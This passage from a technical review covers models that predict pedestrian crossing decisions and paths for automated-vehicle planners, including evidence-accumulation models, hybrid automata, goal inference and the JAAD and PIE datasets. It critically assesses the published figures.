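The input s(t), which includes the effects of braking and signals, is positive when the weighted gap is long enough and negative when it is too short. The term −αA reduces the influence of old evidence, so the pedestrian responds mainly to what the car is doing now. The noise represents imperfect perception and judgement, so the same approaching car leads to different decisions and starting times. When the gap is clearly sufficient, A reaches the threshold quickly. When it is borderline, A stays just below the threshold for a while, so some people set off late and others don't cross at all.

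The model also explains a pattern that a single logistic curve cannot produce. When a car yields, some people cross while it is still far away, and most of the rest wait until it has almost stopped. In the model, the first group reaches the threshold while the gap is long. As the car approaches, the gap shrinks and the evidence for crossing falls. Once the car has slowed enough, the time it would need to reach the crossing grows again, the evidence recovers and the second group sets off. A planner that uses only a probability of crossing could treat the pause as a refusal and speed up just as the pedestrian is about to cross.

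Pekkanen and colleagues tested the model on a second group of 40 people, who physically walked across a simulated street between two cars. They kept the parameters from the headset experiment, adjusting only the effect of the headlights and the point at which a pedestrian considers the first car to have passed. The predicted mean starting times were off by 0.18 s on average when the cars kept their speed, and by 0.44 s when the second car yielded without flashing its headlights. At 15.6 m/s, a car travels almost 7 m in 0.44 s. The predicted starting times also varied more than the observed ones.

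In *Explaining human interactions on the road* (2023), Markkula, Lin and colleagues examined which parts of such a model are necessary. They compared many variants against data from 7,200 trials in which 60 people decided whether and when to cross a virtual street. Only variants with both evidence accumulation and Bayesian perception predicted the two peaks in the times when people started to cross. In Bayesian perception, the simulated pedestrian estimates the car's position and speed from noisy measurements, using a Kalman filter like the one the car uses to track pedestrians.

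Noisy perception also explains why people slow down before crossing in front of a car that does not yield. The pedestrian may slightly misjudge when the car will arrive, and expecting it too late can lead to a collision, whereas expecting it too early only leads to a short wait. This risk makes crossing less attractive, so the simulated pedestrian hesitates. Adding the noise directly to the decision instead made the simulated pedestrian speed up as often as slow down.

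It is less clear whether accumulation models predict better overall. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply them to drivers and pedestrians. Seven compared them with fixed-threshold models, in which a person reacts as soon as a cue is strong enough. Five of these favoured accumulation and one found a partial improvement. The seventh, a pedestrian study by Tian and colleagues (2025), favoured the threshold, but it reused an accumulation model without refitting it. Only ten of the 28 publications tested a model on new data or conditions, and 23 share at least one author with the review.

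The details of the accumulation process are also unsettled. Theisen and colleagues compared seven variants. The best-fitting variant had 105 parameters, five for each combination of gap and speed, while the best model that calculated its parameters from the car's motion had eight. The large model scored better on a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters mildly, and the small model scored slightly better on a stricter measure. In the large model, pedestrians initially leaned towards crossing when the car was fast and therefore far away, as though they formed a first impression from distance and then corrected it. The small model had no such initial leaning and generally predicted too many crossings.

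A planner that only has to decide whether to slow down early can use the logistic curve, with distance or speed as an extra term. If it also has to choose when to drive on in front of a waiting pedestrian, it needs a distribution of the times when the pedestrian might start crossing, and an accumulation model is a good candidate for producing one.

### Whether people treat automated vehicles differently

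Most of the estimates above are based on vehicles with human drivers or on simulated cars that people had little reason to think differed from ordinary ones. Pedestrians who expect an automated vehicle to stop for them may accept shorter gaps in front of it, and may learn to exploit its cautious driving (see the section on interaction).

Researchers have studied how pedestrians respond to driverless cars on real streets by hiding the driver of an ordinary car. Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025), in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, summarise such an experiment by Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016). Most pedestrians stepped out in front of the car without hesitation, though they were more careful when it drove aggressively. Results from other comparisons are mixed on whether automation changes behaviour. According to Motamedi and colleagues, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020) found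 no discernible difference between encounters with automated and human-driven vehicles, while Zhao and colleagues (2022) reported riskier behaviour around automated ones because people expected them to yield. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* reports the largest effect, with the odds of crossing 7.6 times as high for an automated vehicle. For a typical participant, this means the probability of crossing rose from about 26% to 73%.

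These findings conflict less than they appear to. Confident crossing in front of a driverless car shows a change in behaviour only if people hesitate more when a human driver brakes in the same way. On the street, the lack of a driver can also affect pedestrians only if they notice it, whereas an experiment can make the type of vehicle obvious. The 860 decisions behind the largest effect came from only 36 people. Surveys can't settle the question either. Motamedi and colleagues asked 212 people whether they would cross in front of a fully automated vehicle, and feeling in control of the situation was among the factors that predicted their answers. But respondents' average experience with such vehicles was 1.7 on a five-point scale, so most had little experience of the situation they were describing.

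Recordings from the street avoid some of these problems. Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, used nuScenes, a public collection of sensor recordings from Singapore and Boston. They selected 137 adults who crossed in front of the recording vehicle away from junctions, and divided their crossings into 1,875 one-second steps. For each step, a discrete-choice model predicted whether the person would speed up or slow down.

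Discrete-choice models assume that people choose the option with the highest utility, a score for how attractive it is to them. Part of the utility depends on things the researcher can measure, and the rest is random. With the usual assumption about the random part, the probability of choosing option i is e^Vᵢ divided by the sum of e^V over all the options, where V is the measurable part. With two options, this is the logistic formula again, with z equal to the difference between their values of V. Al-Haideri and Farooq's version, ResLogit, adds a small neural network to capture effects that a weighted sum would miss.

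A positive coefficient in the table means the pedestrian is more likely to speed up as the measure increases. The risk measures are high when a collision is near and the car is directly ahead of or behind the pedestrian along their walking direction.

| Measure | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Speed of the car relative to the pedestrian | −0.187 |
| Recent change in relative speed | −0.661 |
| How quickly the car grows in the pedestrian's view | 1.297 |
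| Distance left to walk | 0.099 |
| Risk from ahead, now | 1.900 |
| Risk from behind, now | −3.044 |
| Risk from ahead, 3 s earlier | −2.436 |
| Risk from behind, 3 s earlier | −0.640 |

One interpretation is that people hurry when a car ahead of them is close, but become more careful if the danger has lasted a few seconds. This is tentative, because the model predicted only 58% of 563 test steps correctly, and always predicting "slow down" would have been right 52% of the time. The low accuracy is partly due to how Al-Haideri and Farooq divided the steps into two options. They set the threshold at 99% of the person's current speed, so someone who kept exactly the same pace counted as speeding up. The coefficients are also hard to interpret separately, because a faster car both closes in more quickly and grows more quickly in the pedestrian's view, yet the coefficients for these two measures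 have opposite signs.

The study does not show whether automation changes pedestrian behaviour, because it has no comparison with ordinary cars and does not establish that the recording vehicles were driving themselves. It also leaves out everyone who decided not to cross, so its coefficients describe only what people do once they are on the road and cannot be used in a gap-acceptance model.

A companion paper by Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), *From GEV to ResLogit*, models a pedestrian's next second as a choice among nine options, which combine three changes of speed with three changes of direction. A plain discrete-choice model treats these options as unrelated, although turning slightly left is much more like walking straight than like turning right. Models that specify in advance which options are similar improved the fit only marginally, whereas ResLogit, which learns the similarities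 from the data, fitted substantially better. Most of ResLogit's errors were between neighbouring options, and these matter less to a planner than confusing slowing down with speeding up.

Until better comparisons exist, an engineer can add a term for automation to the gap-acceptance score and test the planner with several values. A value of zero means that pedestrians treat the automated car like any other, so the illustrative probability of crossing in a 4 s gap stays at 45%. A value of 2, close to the largest effect reported above, raises it to 86%. The planner should be able to avoid a collision in both cases.

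## Building a hybrid-automaton model of a crossing pedestrian

A hybrid automaton combines a gap-acceptance rule with an equation of motion for each state, so it predicts whether a pedestrian will cross and where they will be at each moment.

A group at the University of Michigan developed three versions of the model. The first, the unimodal hybrid pedestrian model, predicts a single path. Jayaraman and colleagues fitted it to data from their virtual-reality experiment. *Multimodal Hybrid Pedestrian* (Jayaraman, Robert and colleagues, 2021) describes the second, which predicts several paths and their probabilities. Jayaraman's doctoral thesis, *Human Behavior Modeling and Human Behavior-aware Control of Automated Vehicles* (2021), covers both and adds an interacting model, in which other pedestrians influence the decision to cross.

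### Four states and the rules that link them

The model tracks the pedestrian's position and velocity, (x, y, vx, vy), where x runs along the road, y runs across the road, and the crosswalk is at x = 0. The pedestrian is always in one of four states. Conditions on position and velocity, called guards, determine the state, and resets change the velocity when the state changes.

| State | Guard in the unimodal model | Motion in this state |
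|---|---|---|
| Approach | vx is not zero, and x and vx have opposite signs | Constant speed along the sidewalk, towards the crosswalk |
| Wait | vx and vy are both zero | Standing still |
| Cross | vy is not zero | Constant speed across the road |
| Walk away | vx is not zero, and x and vx have the same sign | Constant speed along the sidewalk, away from the crosswalk |

Suppose a pedestrian is 6 m before the crosswalk, at x = −6 m, and walks along the sidewalk at 1.5 m/s. They are approaching, because x is negative and vx is positive. If they keep going, x becomes positive after 4 s and they are walking away. If they decide to cross, a reset turns their velocity by 90°, setting vx to zero and vy to the speed at which people start crossing. Within each state, the model makes the same prediction as the constant-velocity baseline, and it improves on that baseline by predicting when the state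 will change.

These guards need adjustment before they work on real tracks. Measured velocities are almost never exactly zero, so a standing person would rarely count as waiting. The person in our scene, who walks straight towards the kerb, has a nonzero vy and would count as crossing while still on the sidewalk. An implementation therefore needs a minimum speed for walking and should check the map to see whether the person is on the road.

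At a junction, the model also has to identify which of several crosswalks the person is approaching. The multimodal version classifies them as approaching a crosswalk if their heading is within 45° of the direction to it.

### The decision to step out

The switch from waiting to crossing matters most for the car. The model allows this switch only in a decision zone, which extends 3 m along the sidewalk on either side of the crosswalk. When a vehicle passes the pedestrian, a new gap starts, and a classifier estimates the probability that the pedestrian will accept it. The unimodal model predicts a crossing if this probability is above 0.5.

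The classifier is a support-vector machine. Training finds the boundary that separates accepted from rejected gaps with the widest margin, and a function called a kernel allows this boundary to curve. A new gap gets a score according to its distance from the boundary, and a logistic curve converts the score into a probability. The unimodal model's classifier has seven inputs:

- the distance to the nearest approaching vehicle
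- the speed of that vehicle
- the time the pedestrian has waited
- their distance from the kerb
- their distance from the crosswalk
- their average speed over the previous second
- the share of that second they spent looking at vehicles

Once a pedestrian has accepted a gap, the model draws their starting delay from an exponential distribution and their starting speed from a normal distribution, both fitted to the recorded crossings. An exponential distribution makes very short delays the most likely. With a mean of 1 s, for example, 39% of pedestrians would set off within half a second. Such short delays are plausible for someone who chose the gap before it opened, but less so for the participants in Theisen and colleagues' video experiment, who took about a second to decide.

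Drawing a new delay at every update can also make the predicted path jump back and forth. A planner would get steadier predictions from a few fixed delays, each with its own probability.

### The predict-and-update loop

The unimodal model looks up to 6 s ahead in steps of 0.1 s. At each update, the software goes through the following cycle:

1. Take the latest estimates of the pedestrian's position, velocity and state.
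2. Move the pedestrian forward by one time step, using the motion for the current state, and increase the uncertainty of the predicted position.
3. Move the nearest approaching vehicle forward at constant speed.
4. If a gap starts while the pedestrian is in the decision zone, run the classifier on the predicted positions.
5. If the pedestrian meets a guard, or the delay after accepting a gap has run out, change the state and reset the velocity.
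6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the end of the prediction horizon.
7. When a new measurement arrives, correct the estimates and start again.

Steps 2 and 7 use a Kalman filter, as in tracking. Because there are no measurements of the future, the uncertainty grows throughout the prediction. If the initial speed estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, this alone adds a standard deviation of 1.2 m to the predicted position after 6 s.

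The classifier also needs inputs for the future. The software calculates distances from the predicted positions and assumes that the pedestrian keeps looking at vehicles as much as they did in the last observed second.

When the ego vehicle is the nearest vehicle, an engineer should run the prediction once for each candidate plan, replacing the constant speed in step 3 with the speeds from that plan.

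### What the model assumes

The unimodal model rests on these assumptions:

- Pedestrians respond mainly to the nearest approaching vehicle.
- The car has an accurate map of the sidewalks and crosswalks, and its measurement errors have known limits.
- Everyone who approaches the crosswalk intends to cross.
- Pedestrians keep a constant velocity within each state.
- They cross only at the crosswalk, so nobody jaywalks.
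- They accept gaps only in the decision zone.
- They make one decision per gap, when it starts, and keep to it.
- They always wait before crossing, if only for an instant.

The multimodal and interacting models drop the assumption that everyone intends to cross, but keep the others.

Making only one decision per gap causes errors when a pedestrian arrives late. Suppose a car passes when a pedestrian is 6 m from the crosswalk, and the next car is 10 s behind. At 1.5 m/s, the pedestrian enters the decision zone 2 s later, which leaves 8 s, enough to reach the crosswalk and cross a two-lane road. But in the version of the model that Jayaraman, Robert and colleagues (2020) built into a vehicle controller in *Efficient Behavior-aware Control of Automated Vehicles at Crosswalks*, the pedestrian has to wait for the next gap because this one started before they entered the zone. The car would then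 predict that the pedestrian will stay on the sidewalk despite having plenty of time to cross.

The rule also fails when the car yields. A pedestrian who rejects a 3 s gap may well cross once the car has slowed down, as many did in the experiments on yielding vehicles. In the automaton, the rejection lasts until the car has passed, unless the tracker detects that the person has started to move. That detection comes too late to predict the crossing.

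An engineer can fix both problems by rerunning the classifier when the pedestrian enters the decision zone and when the car clearly begins to brake. As with any gap-acceptance rule, the classifier should not run at every time step.

### From one path to several

The multimodal model first estimates whether the person wants to cross at this crosswalk, using a second support-vector machine and 3 s of observation. Its inputs are the share of time the person looked at the nearest vehicle, and the mean and variation of their speed, distance from the kerb and distance from the crosswalk. The idea is that people who want to cross tend to slow down and walk closer to the kerb.

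Suppose someone has just reached the crosswalk as a new gap starts. The probability that they intend to cross, p(C), is 0.7. The probability that they accept this gap if they do intend to cross, p(GA), is 0.4. The prediction splits into three paths:

| Path | Probability | Position after 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Cross now | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 2.4 m into the road |
| Wait | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | At the kerb |
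| Walk past | 1 − 0.7 = 0.30 | 3 m further along the sidewalk |

The positions assume a delay of 0.5 s, a crossing speed of 1.6 m/s and a walking speed of 1.5 m/s along the sidewalk.

The transition formula printed in the thesis contains an error, as it assigns p(C) × p(GA) to both waiting and crossing. In the example, both would have a probability of 0.28, and the probabilities of the three paths would add up to 0.86 instead of 1. The probability of waiting should be p(C) × (1 − p(GA)), as in the table.

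Paths can branch again within the 6 s horizon. If another gap starts and the waiting person has a 50% chance of accepting it, the waiting path splits into two paths with probability 0.21 each. In the model, a person who reaches the far side is equally likely to turn left or right, so the crossing path splits into two paths with probability 0.14 each. A planner can merge these two paths because the person has already left the road.

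Jayaraman also keeps one path that follows the constant-velocity baseline throughout, so that the model performs at least as well as the baseline, though this is guaranteed only for the best of the predicted paths. The extra path also takes probability from the others. If its weight is 0.1, the probability of crossing immediately falls from 0.28 to 0.25.

### How well the classifiers predicted decisions

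The developers first tested the model on the virtual-reality data. The 30 participants, whose average age was 22.5, carried virtual balls across a one-way street. Cars appeared 150 m away at intervals of 3 or 5 s, and participants earned a bonus for crossing quickly and safely. The 540 crossings yielded 508 accepted and 1,195 rejected gaps, excluding outliers.

The multimodal model also used data from inD, a public collection of drone recordings. The data came from a four-way junction in Germany without traffic lights and contained 2,100 pedestrian tracks, with 601 accepted and 2,926 rejected gaps. The vehicles had human drivers. Because the recordings do not show where pedestrians looked, the model used the direction they were heading instead of gaze.

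In both cases, the classifiers were trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. The table shows how well they identified accepted gaps.

| Data and classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Virtual reality, support-vector machine | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| inD, logistic regression | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
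| inD, support-vector machine | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The support-vector machine was clearly better than logistic regression, but its recall was 0.70 to 0.73, so it missed 27% to 30% of accepted gaps. Each miss makes the unimodal model predict that the pedestrian will wait when they in fact cross. The multimodal model keeps the crossing path at a lower probability, so the planner can still account for it.

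Distance to the vehicle was the most useful input in virtual reality. Removing it lowered recall from 0.73 to 0.55. Removing gaze made no real difference, perhaps because almost everyone who wants to cross looks at the traffic, whether or not they then accept the gap.

The model's precision may be lower in ordinary use than it was on inD. The accuracy, precision and recall together imply that pedestrians accepted about a third of the gaps in the test, compared with 17% in the full dataset. If they accepted only 17% and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 0.79 to about 0.61, and roughly two in five predicted crossings would be false alarms.

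The probabilities also need correcting. Because rejected gaps far outnumbered accepted ones, the developers resampled the training data to balance them. A classifier trained on balanced data overestimates the probability of crossing on a street where pedestrians reject most gaps. On inD, there were 4.9 rejected gaps for every accepted one, so the odds of crossing should be divided by about 4.9. An output of 0.40 then becomes 0.12, and the probability of crossing now in our example drops from 0.28 to 0.08. Without this correction, a planner that weighs crossings by their probability will brake too often.

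On inD, the intent classifier did only slightly better than a rule that predicts everyone will cross. Its accuracy was 0.89, and its F1 score for people who crossed was 0.93. Its precision and recall imply that about 86% of the test cases were crossers, so the rule would have an accuracy of about 0.86 and an F1 score of about 0.92.

The classifier is only useful if it can identify people who will not cross. It found 69% of them, but its precision for this group was 0.59, so the pedestrian did cross in 41% of the cases it labelled as not crossing. A planner should therefore not ignore someone because of this label. The label also describes behaviour rather than a state of mind, since Jayaraman counted people as having crossing intent if they later crossed.

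The classifier recognised crossing intent on average 2.5 m before the crosswalk, a distance a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers in about 1.7 s. For pedestrians further away, the 6 s prediction depends on a guess about whether they want to cross.

It isn't clear which inputs matter most for predicting intent. Jayaraman's ranking puts distance from the kerb first, but it also includes the vehicle's speed, distance, lane and direction. The intent classifier's stated inputs include none of these four, so the ranking may be for a different model.

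### Adding nearby pedestrians

The interacting model has the same four states and the same intent classifier inputs, but its gap classifier, used for the crossing decision, also takes the weighted distance to other pedestrians, the current state of the closest one, and the size of the group. Pedestrians belong to the same group if they stay within 1 m of each other for at least 75% of the time they are both visible.

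Each neighbour's weight is proportional to 1/d², where d is its distance. For neighbours 2 m and 6 m away, the weights are 1/4 and 1/36, or 0.9 and 0.1 after scaling to add up to one. The weighted distance is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 m.

Jayaraman tested this version on nuScenes, which Al-Haideri and Farooq also used. The data contained 434 accepted and 1,384 rejected gaps. The new inputs raised the gap classifier's accuracy from 0.68 to 0.80 and its precision from 0.46 to 0.69, but its recall only from 0.66 to 0.71. Information about other pedestrians therefore mainly prevented false predictions of a crossing.

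The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain. Jayaraman reports that it is statistically significant, but that calculation covers 778 cases, while the test set contained 270 gaps. The improvement also doesn't prove that pedestrians influence each other. If one person is crossing, there is probably a safe gap, and someone next to them may be responding to the same gap. The reason for the pattern matters little for prediction, as long as the pattern also holds on other streets.

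Jayaraman varied the region in which the model considers neighbours, from 3 to 20 m long and from 60° to 180° wide, to find out which neighbours matter. The classifier did best with regions of up to 10 m and 120°, so the final model ignores anyone outside them. However, each combination had at most 300 cases, and only 20% of those were for testing. The cases also differed between regions, because each test included only people with at least one neighbour in the region. People with someone right beside them may simply be easier to predict. The 10 m limit is a reasonable default for reducing computation, but it does not establish how far social influence reaches.

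### How well the predicted paths matched

In virtual reality, the unimodal model and the constant-velocity baseline had similar displacement errors up to 2 s ahead. Beyond that, the unimodal model had smaller errors, and its advantage grew with the prediction horizon. The test suited the unimodal model because it assumes that everyone will cross, and everyone in the experiment did.

The inD recordings were a harder test because some people walked past the crosswalk. The multimodal model's most probable path was no better than the unimodal model or the constant-velocity baseline. The multimodal model did better only when judged by the best of its several paths, which is a generous measure (see the section on testing). A planner that needs a single path would therefore not have benefited from the multimodal model on these recordings.

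For a planner that considers all the predicted paths, it matters how often the pedestrian ends up somewhere the model predicted. Jayaraman measured this by dividing the ground into 0.2 m squares and marking those with a predicted probability of at least 1%. At each time step, the prediction counted as correct if the pedestrian's true position was in a marked square. For a 6 s horizon, the multimodal model scored about 50%, much higher than the baselines.

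This score is too low for the marked area to serve as a safety boundary. It is defined as an average over all time steps up to the horizon, including the easy early ones, so the chance that the pedestrian is inside the marked area at 6 s is probably even lower.

The 1% threshold may be part of the problem. As a prediction becomes less certain, its probability spreads over more squares, so each square receives less. If the position is uncertain by more than about 0.8 m in each direction, no square on that path reaches 1%. The rule as written therefore shrinks or removes the marked area when the car should be most careful. An engineer can avoid this by marking the smallest area that contains a fixed share of the total probability, such as 95%.

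Coverage also has to be weighed against the size of the predicted area, since an area that included the whole street would always contain the pedestrian. For comparison, Jayaraman used the reachable set, which contains every position the pedestrian could occupy at a given time. If the pedestrian's top speed is 2.5 m/s, this set after 6 s is a circle with a radius of 15 m and an area of about 707 m².

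The thesis compares the two areas inconsistently. Jayaraman describes the measure as the predicted area divided by the reachable set, so a high value means a cautious prediction that covers a large area. The formula for the multimodal model inverts this ratio. The formula for the interacting model matches the description, but according to the caption of the results graph, a high value indicates a small predicted area. The text and caption also disagree on whether the interacting model's value was higher or lower than its competitor's. Readers therefore cannot tell from the results whether better coverage came from better predictions or from a larger area.

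That competitor was Trajectron++, a neural network that represents road users as points in a graph and their interactions as links between them. On nuScenes, its best path was slightly closer to the true one than the interacting model's best path. But it had an advantage on this measure because it generated 20 paths, while the interacting model generated at most 10. Trajectron++ also had better coverage at short horizons but worse coverage at long ones.

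The interacting hybrid model was faster than Trajectron++, taking 0.09 s rather than 0.21 s to predict up to 6 s ahead on the same desktop computer. Our car travels 1.4 m in 0.09 s and 3.3 m in 0.21 s. The multimodal model took 0.021 s in a separate test on that computer. Hybrid models save time because they run their classifiers only at decision points and otherwise extrapolate at constant velocity.

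This comparison included only people who crossed and ended when they reached the other side, so it does not measure how often either model would make a car brake for someone who stays on the sidewalk. The information about nearby pedestrians could not improve the best path, because it changes only the probabilities of the paths. The paths themselves are the same as in the multimodal model.

### Later models with more states and more decisions

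Later models, mostly for simulators, extend the same approach to behaviour that four states cannot represent. *A Hierarchical Forecasting Model of Pedestrian Crossing Behavior for Autonomous Vehicle* (Yang, Lopez Pulgarin and Herrmann, 2024) simulates pedestrians who respond to an automated vehicle in shared spaces. The model has states such as waiting, walking and running, and predicts movement separately in each.

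In *ARCANE-PedSynth* (Riaz, Wielgosz and López Peña, 2026), simulated pedestrians have 12 states, including hesitating, jaywalking, pausing in the road and turning back. The five character types, which include older people and parents with children, differ in speed, attention and willingness to cross. If a vehicle comes too close during a crossing, the pedestrian stops and may retreat. After waiting for 6 to 18 s, depending on their type, pedestrians either give up or suddenly step out.

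Under this system's gap rule, a pedestrian crosses if the time until the nearest collision is longer than the time needed to cross, plus a personal threshold of 3 to 6 s and a safety margin of 0.5 to 1 s. On a 7 m road at a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, this requires a gap of 8.5 to 12 s, far longer than many people accepted in the experiments described earlier. In practice, however, Riaz and colleagues make pedestrians who are due to cross step out when the ego vehicle is 10 to 40 m away, a distance our car covers in 0.6 to 2.6 s.

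These rules are meant to produce training data with many crossings. They raise the share of pedestrians who cross from 9%, the usual figure in the driving simulator CARLA, to between 40% and 75%. The resulting recordings can help a network learn what rare events such as a retreat look like. But the developers chose how often pedestrians cross in these recordings, so the network needs real recordings to learn how likely a crossing is.

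Learned predictors can also use the automaton's inputs without its states. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) describes a model that combines a pedestrian's past positions, the time to collision with nearby vehicles, and information about the crossing zone. The model can learn gradual speed changes that constant-velocity states leave out, but an engineer can no longer trace an error to a particular guard or decision.

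Wang and colleagues replace the single decision per gap with a new choice every 0.3 s. Their simulated pedestrian can stop, walk, run or step back, so it can hesitate at the kerb or abandon a crossing halfway. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which represents choosing actions without knowing the full situation. In this case, the pedestrian has only noisy estimates of how vehicles are moving. It learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with rewards for reaching the other side and penalties for collisions, near misses, delays and unnecessary effort.

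This model also has a more plausible reaction time. Whenever pedestrians change their action, they start moving after a delay with a mean of 0.35 s and a standard deviation of 0.15 s, whereas delays close to zero are the most likely under the hybrid automaton's exponential distribution. As traffic became denser, the simulated pedestrians hesitated more, abandoned more crossings and more often crossed in stages, as real pedestrians do.

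In 10,000 CARLA trials, vehicles hit the simulated pedestrian 7.5% of the time, compared with 23.3% for the simulator's standard pedestrian. Both rates are far higher than on real streets, partly because the vehicles did not yield to pedestrians. Wang and colleagues mostly checked whether the effects went in the right direction, and did not fit the model to large sets of human data. The model is therefore better suited to testing how a planner handles hesitation and retreat than to supplying crossing probabilities for a real car's braking decisions.

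## Inferring a pedestrian's goal and crossing intent

The intent classifier in the multimodal hybrid automaton did only slightly better than a rule that predicts everyone will cross. Its inputs were limited, mainly to averages of a person's speed and position over 3 s. Other methods use more of what a car can observe, such as the route someone has taken so far or the video of their last few steps.

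### Working back from a path to a goal

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, assume that people walk efficiently to their goals, so the path someone has walked so far is evidence of where they are going. The method uses recorded paths to learn a penalty per metre for each kind of ground, based on how much people avoid it. If most people keep to the sidewalk when cutting across a car park would be shorter, the car park gets a higher penalty. Because the penalties depend on the kind of ground rather than the location, the model can also predict paths on a street with no recorded paths.

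People don't always take the cheapest route, so the model only makes cheaper routes more likely. The probability of a path to a given goal is proportional to e^(−cost), so a path that costs one unit more is 2.7 times less likely. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each goal, given the path so far:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × e^(−detour)

P(goal) is the prior probability of the goal, before the person has moved. According to Camara and colleagues, Ziebart's group took it from earlier recordings or, where there were none, from features of the surroundings such as doors. The detour is roughly the extra cost of the path so far for someone with that goal. It equals the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the current position, minus the lowest cost of reaching it from the start.

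Suppose a person starts 10 m from a bus stop across the road and 10 m from a shop on the near side, and each metre has a cost of 1. They walk 4 m straight towards the bus stop, which leaves them 6 m from it and 8 m from the shop. The detour is 4 + 6 − 10 = 0 for the bus stop and 4 + 8 − 10 = 2 for the shop. With priors of 0.3 for the bus stop and 0.7 for the shop, the probability of the bus stop is now 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × e⁻²), or 76%. If each metre had a cost of 0.5, it would be 54%. The learned costs therefore also determine how quickly the probabilities shift towards one goal.

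In *Activity Forecasting*, Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012) extended the method to video. Their software labels the ground as grass, pavement, sidewalk and so on, and treats the tracker's output as a noisy measurement of the person's true position. They tested it on 92 outdoor videos of people walking through two scenes or to and from parked cars. When the model knew the start and the goal, it gave the person's actual next step an average probability of about 20%. A model that looked only one step ahead gave it 14%, and guessing at random among the nine possible steps gives 11%. Costs learned in one scene worked about as well in the other.

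When the goal was unknown, the predicted path was close to its best after the model had seen about 30% of the walk. On a 30 m walk at 1.5 m/s, that takes 6 s, and a car may not see the person for that long. The distance measure also did not fully count timing errors, because it matched nearby points on the two paths even if the person reached them at different times. These errors matter because a car needs to predict when someone will be on the road as well as where.

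*Intent-Aware Long-Term Prediction of Pedestrian Motion* (Karasev, Ayvaci and colleagues, 2016) treats the goal as a hidden variable in a process that allows sudden changes. It also includes traffic lights, so the pedestrian's best route can change when a light changes. *Goal-Directed Pedestrian Prediction* (Rehder and Kloeden) likewise treats prediction as planning towards a hidden destination, and aims to protect pedestrians from cars.

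All these methods predict a pedestrian's route better than they predict behaviour at the kerb, where the car's decision depends on timing. While a person stands still, the time they spend adds the same cost for every goal, so the goal probabilities do not change. A model therefore needs other cues to distinguish someone who is waiting at the kerb and watching the traffic from someone who is standing there looking at a phone.

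### Combining several cues with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule works for any cue whose frequency is known among people who want to cross and people who don't. Suppose 30% of the people near a crosswalk want to cross there. Slowing down at the kerb has a probability of 0.6 for those who want to cross and 0.2 for the others. When the car sees someone slow down, the probability that they want to cross becomes

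0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.56

The person then turns their head towards the road, which has a probability of 0.7 for people who want to cross and 0.4 for the others. The 0.56 becomes the new prior, and the result is

0.56 × 0.7 / (0.56 × 0.7 + 0.44 × 0.4) = 0.69

The second step assumes that, among people with the same intent, those who slow down are no more likely to turn their heads than those who don't. If everyone who slowed down also turned their head, the head turn would add no information and the probability should stay at 0.56.

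Software can make this mistake worse by counting one cue many times. If the person slows down over half a second and the program updates ten times a second, it may multiply the odds by three on each of five updates, raising the probability from 30% to 99%. An engineer should count the slowing once or model how each measurement depends on the one before.

The frequencies should also come from recordings, because intuition can be wrong even about whether a cue makes crossing more or less likely. In the PIE recordings, Vinkestijn and You found that 34% of the people who went on to cross were standing still four seconds earlier, compared with 64% of those who did not cross. Standing still was therefore evidence against a crossing. About 27% of their test cases at this range were crossings. Starting from that rate, a turned head, which was about twice as common among crossers, raises the probability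 of crossing to 42%. If the person is also standing still, it falls to 28%.

### Switching between walking and standing

Bayes' rule can combine cues about what a person wants, but the car must also predict how the person will move next. The model by Kooij and colleagues connects the two with a switching linear dynamical system, which has one equation of motion for walking, one for standing, and a probability of switching between them at each time step. It resembles the hybrid automaton, but it keeps a probability for each state instead of selecting one, and updates both probabilities with every measurement.

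In the simplest version, the probability of switching is constant, so the model detects a stop only after the person has begun to slow down. Kooij and colleagues made this probability depend on three conditions: whether the pedestrian has seen the car, whether the two are on course to come dangerously close, and whether the pedestrian has reached the kerb. The car cannot observe these conditions directly, so it estimates them from the pedestrian's head direction, the expected closest distance between pedestrian and car, and the pedestrian's distance to the kerb.

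Suppose a walking person has a 1% chance of stopping in any tenth of a second. The chance of stopping within half a second is then about 5%. If all three conditions hold and the chance rises to 20% per tenth of a second, the chance within half a second is about 67%. The model can then predict the stop while the person is still walking at full speed.

In this model, a pedestrian who looks at the car is more likely to stop, whereas in the Bayes example a head turn was evidence that the pedestrian wanted to cross. Both can be true, because a person who wants to cross may look at the traffic, see that a car is too close and wait. The glance raises the probability that the person wants to cross but lowers the probability that they will step out now. A program that uses head direction to compute a single crossing score mixes up these two effects.

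The small staged experiment behind the model supports the mechanism, but estimating the switching probabilities for ordinary streets would require much larger recordings.

### What the JAAD and PIE datasets label

Researchers train most video-based classifiers on two public collections of dashcam recordings, JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) and PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation).

| | JAAD | PIE |
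|---|---|---|
| Footage | 346 clips of 5 to 10 s | More than 6 hours |
| Place and weather | North America and Europe, varied weather | Toronto, clear weather |
| Pedestrians | 2,786 with boxes around them, 686 of them with behaviour labels | 1,842, with their crossing behaviour |
| Motion of the recording car | Categories such as "moving slow" or "decelerating" | Measured speed, position and heading |

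PIE also includes labels for traffic lights, signs and crosswalks, along with the viewers' judgements of whether each person wanted to cross. Most classifiers are trained on whether the person actually crossed instead of on those judgements.

In the standard test, a classifier is given 16 video frames, or 0.53 s, and predicts whether a pedestrian will start to cross 1 to 2 s later. That is long enough to show a turned head or a change of pace but too short to show how long the pedestrian has been waiting.

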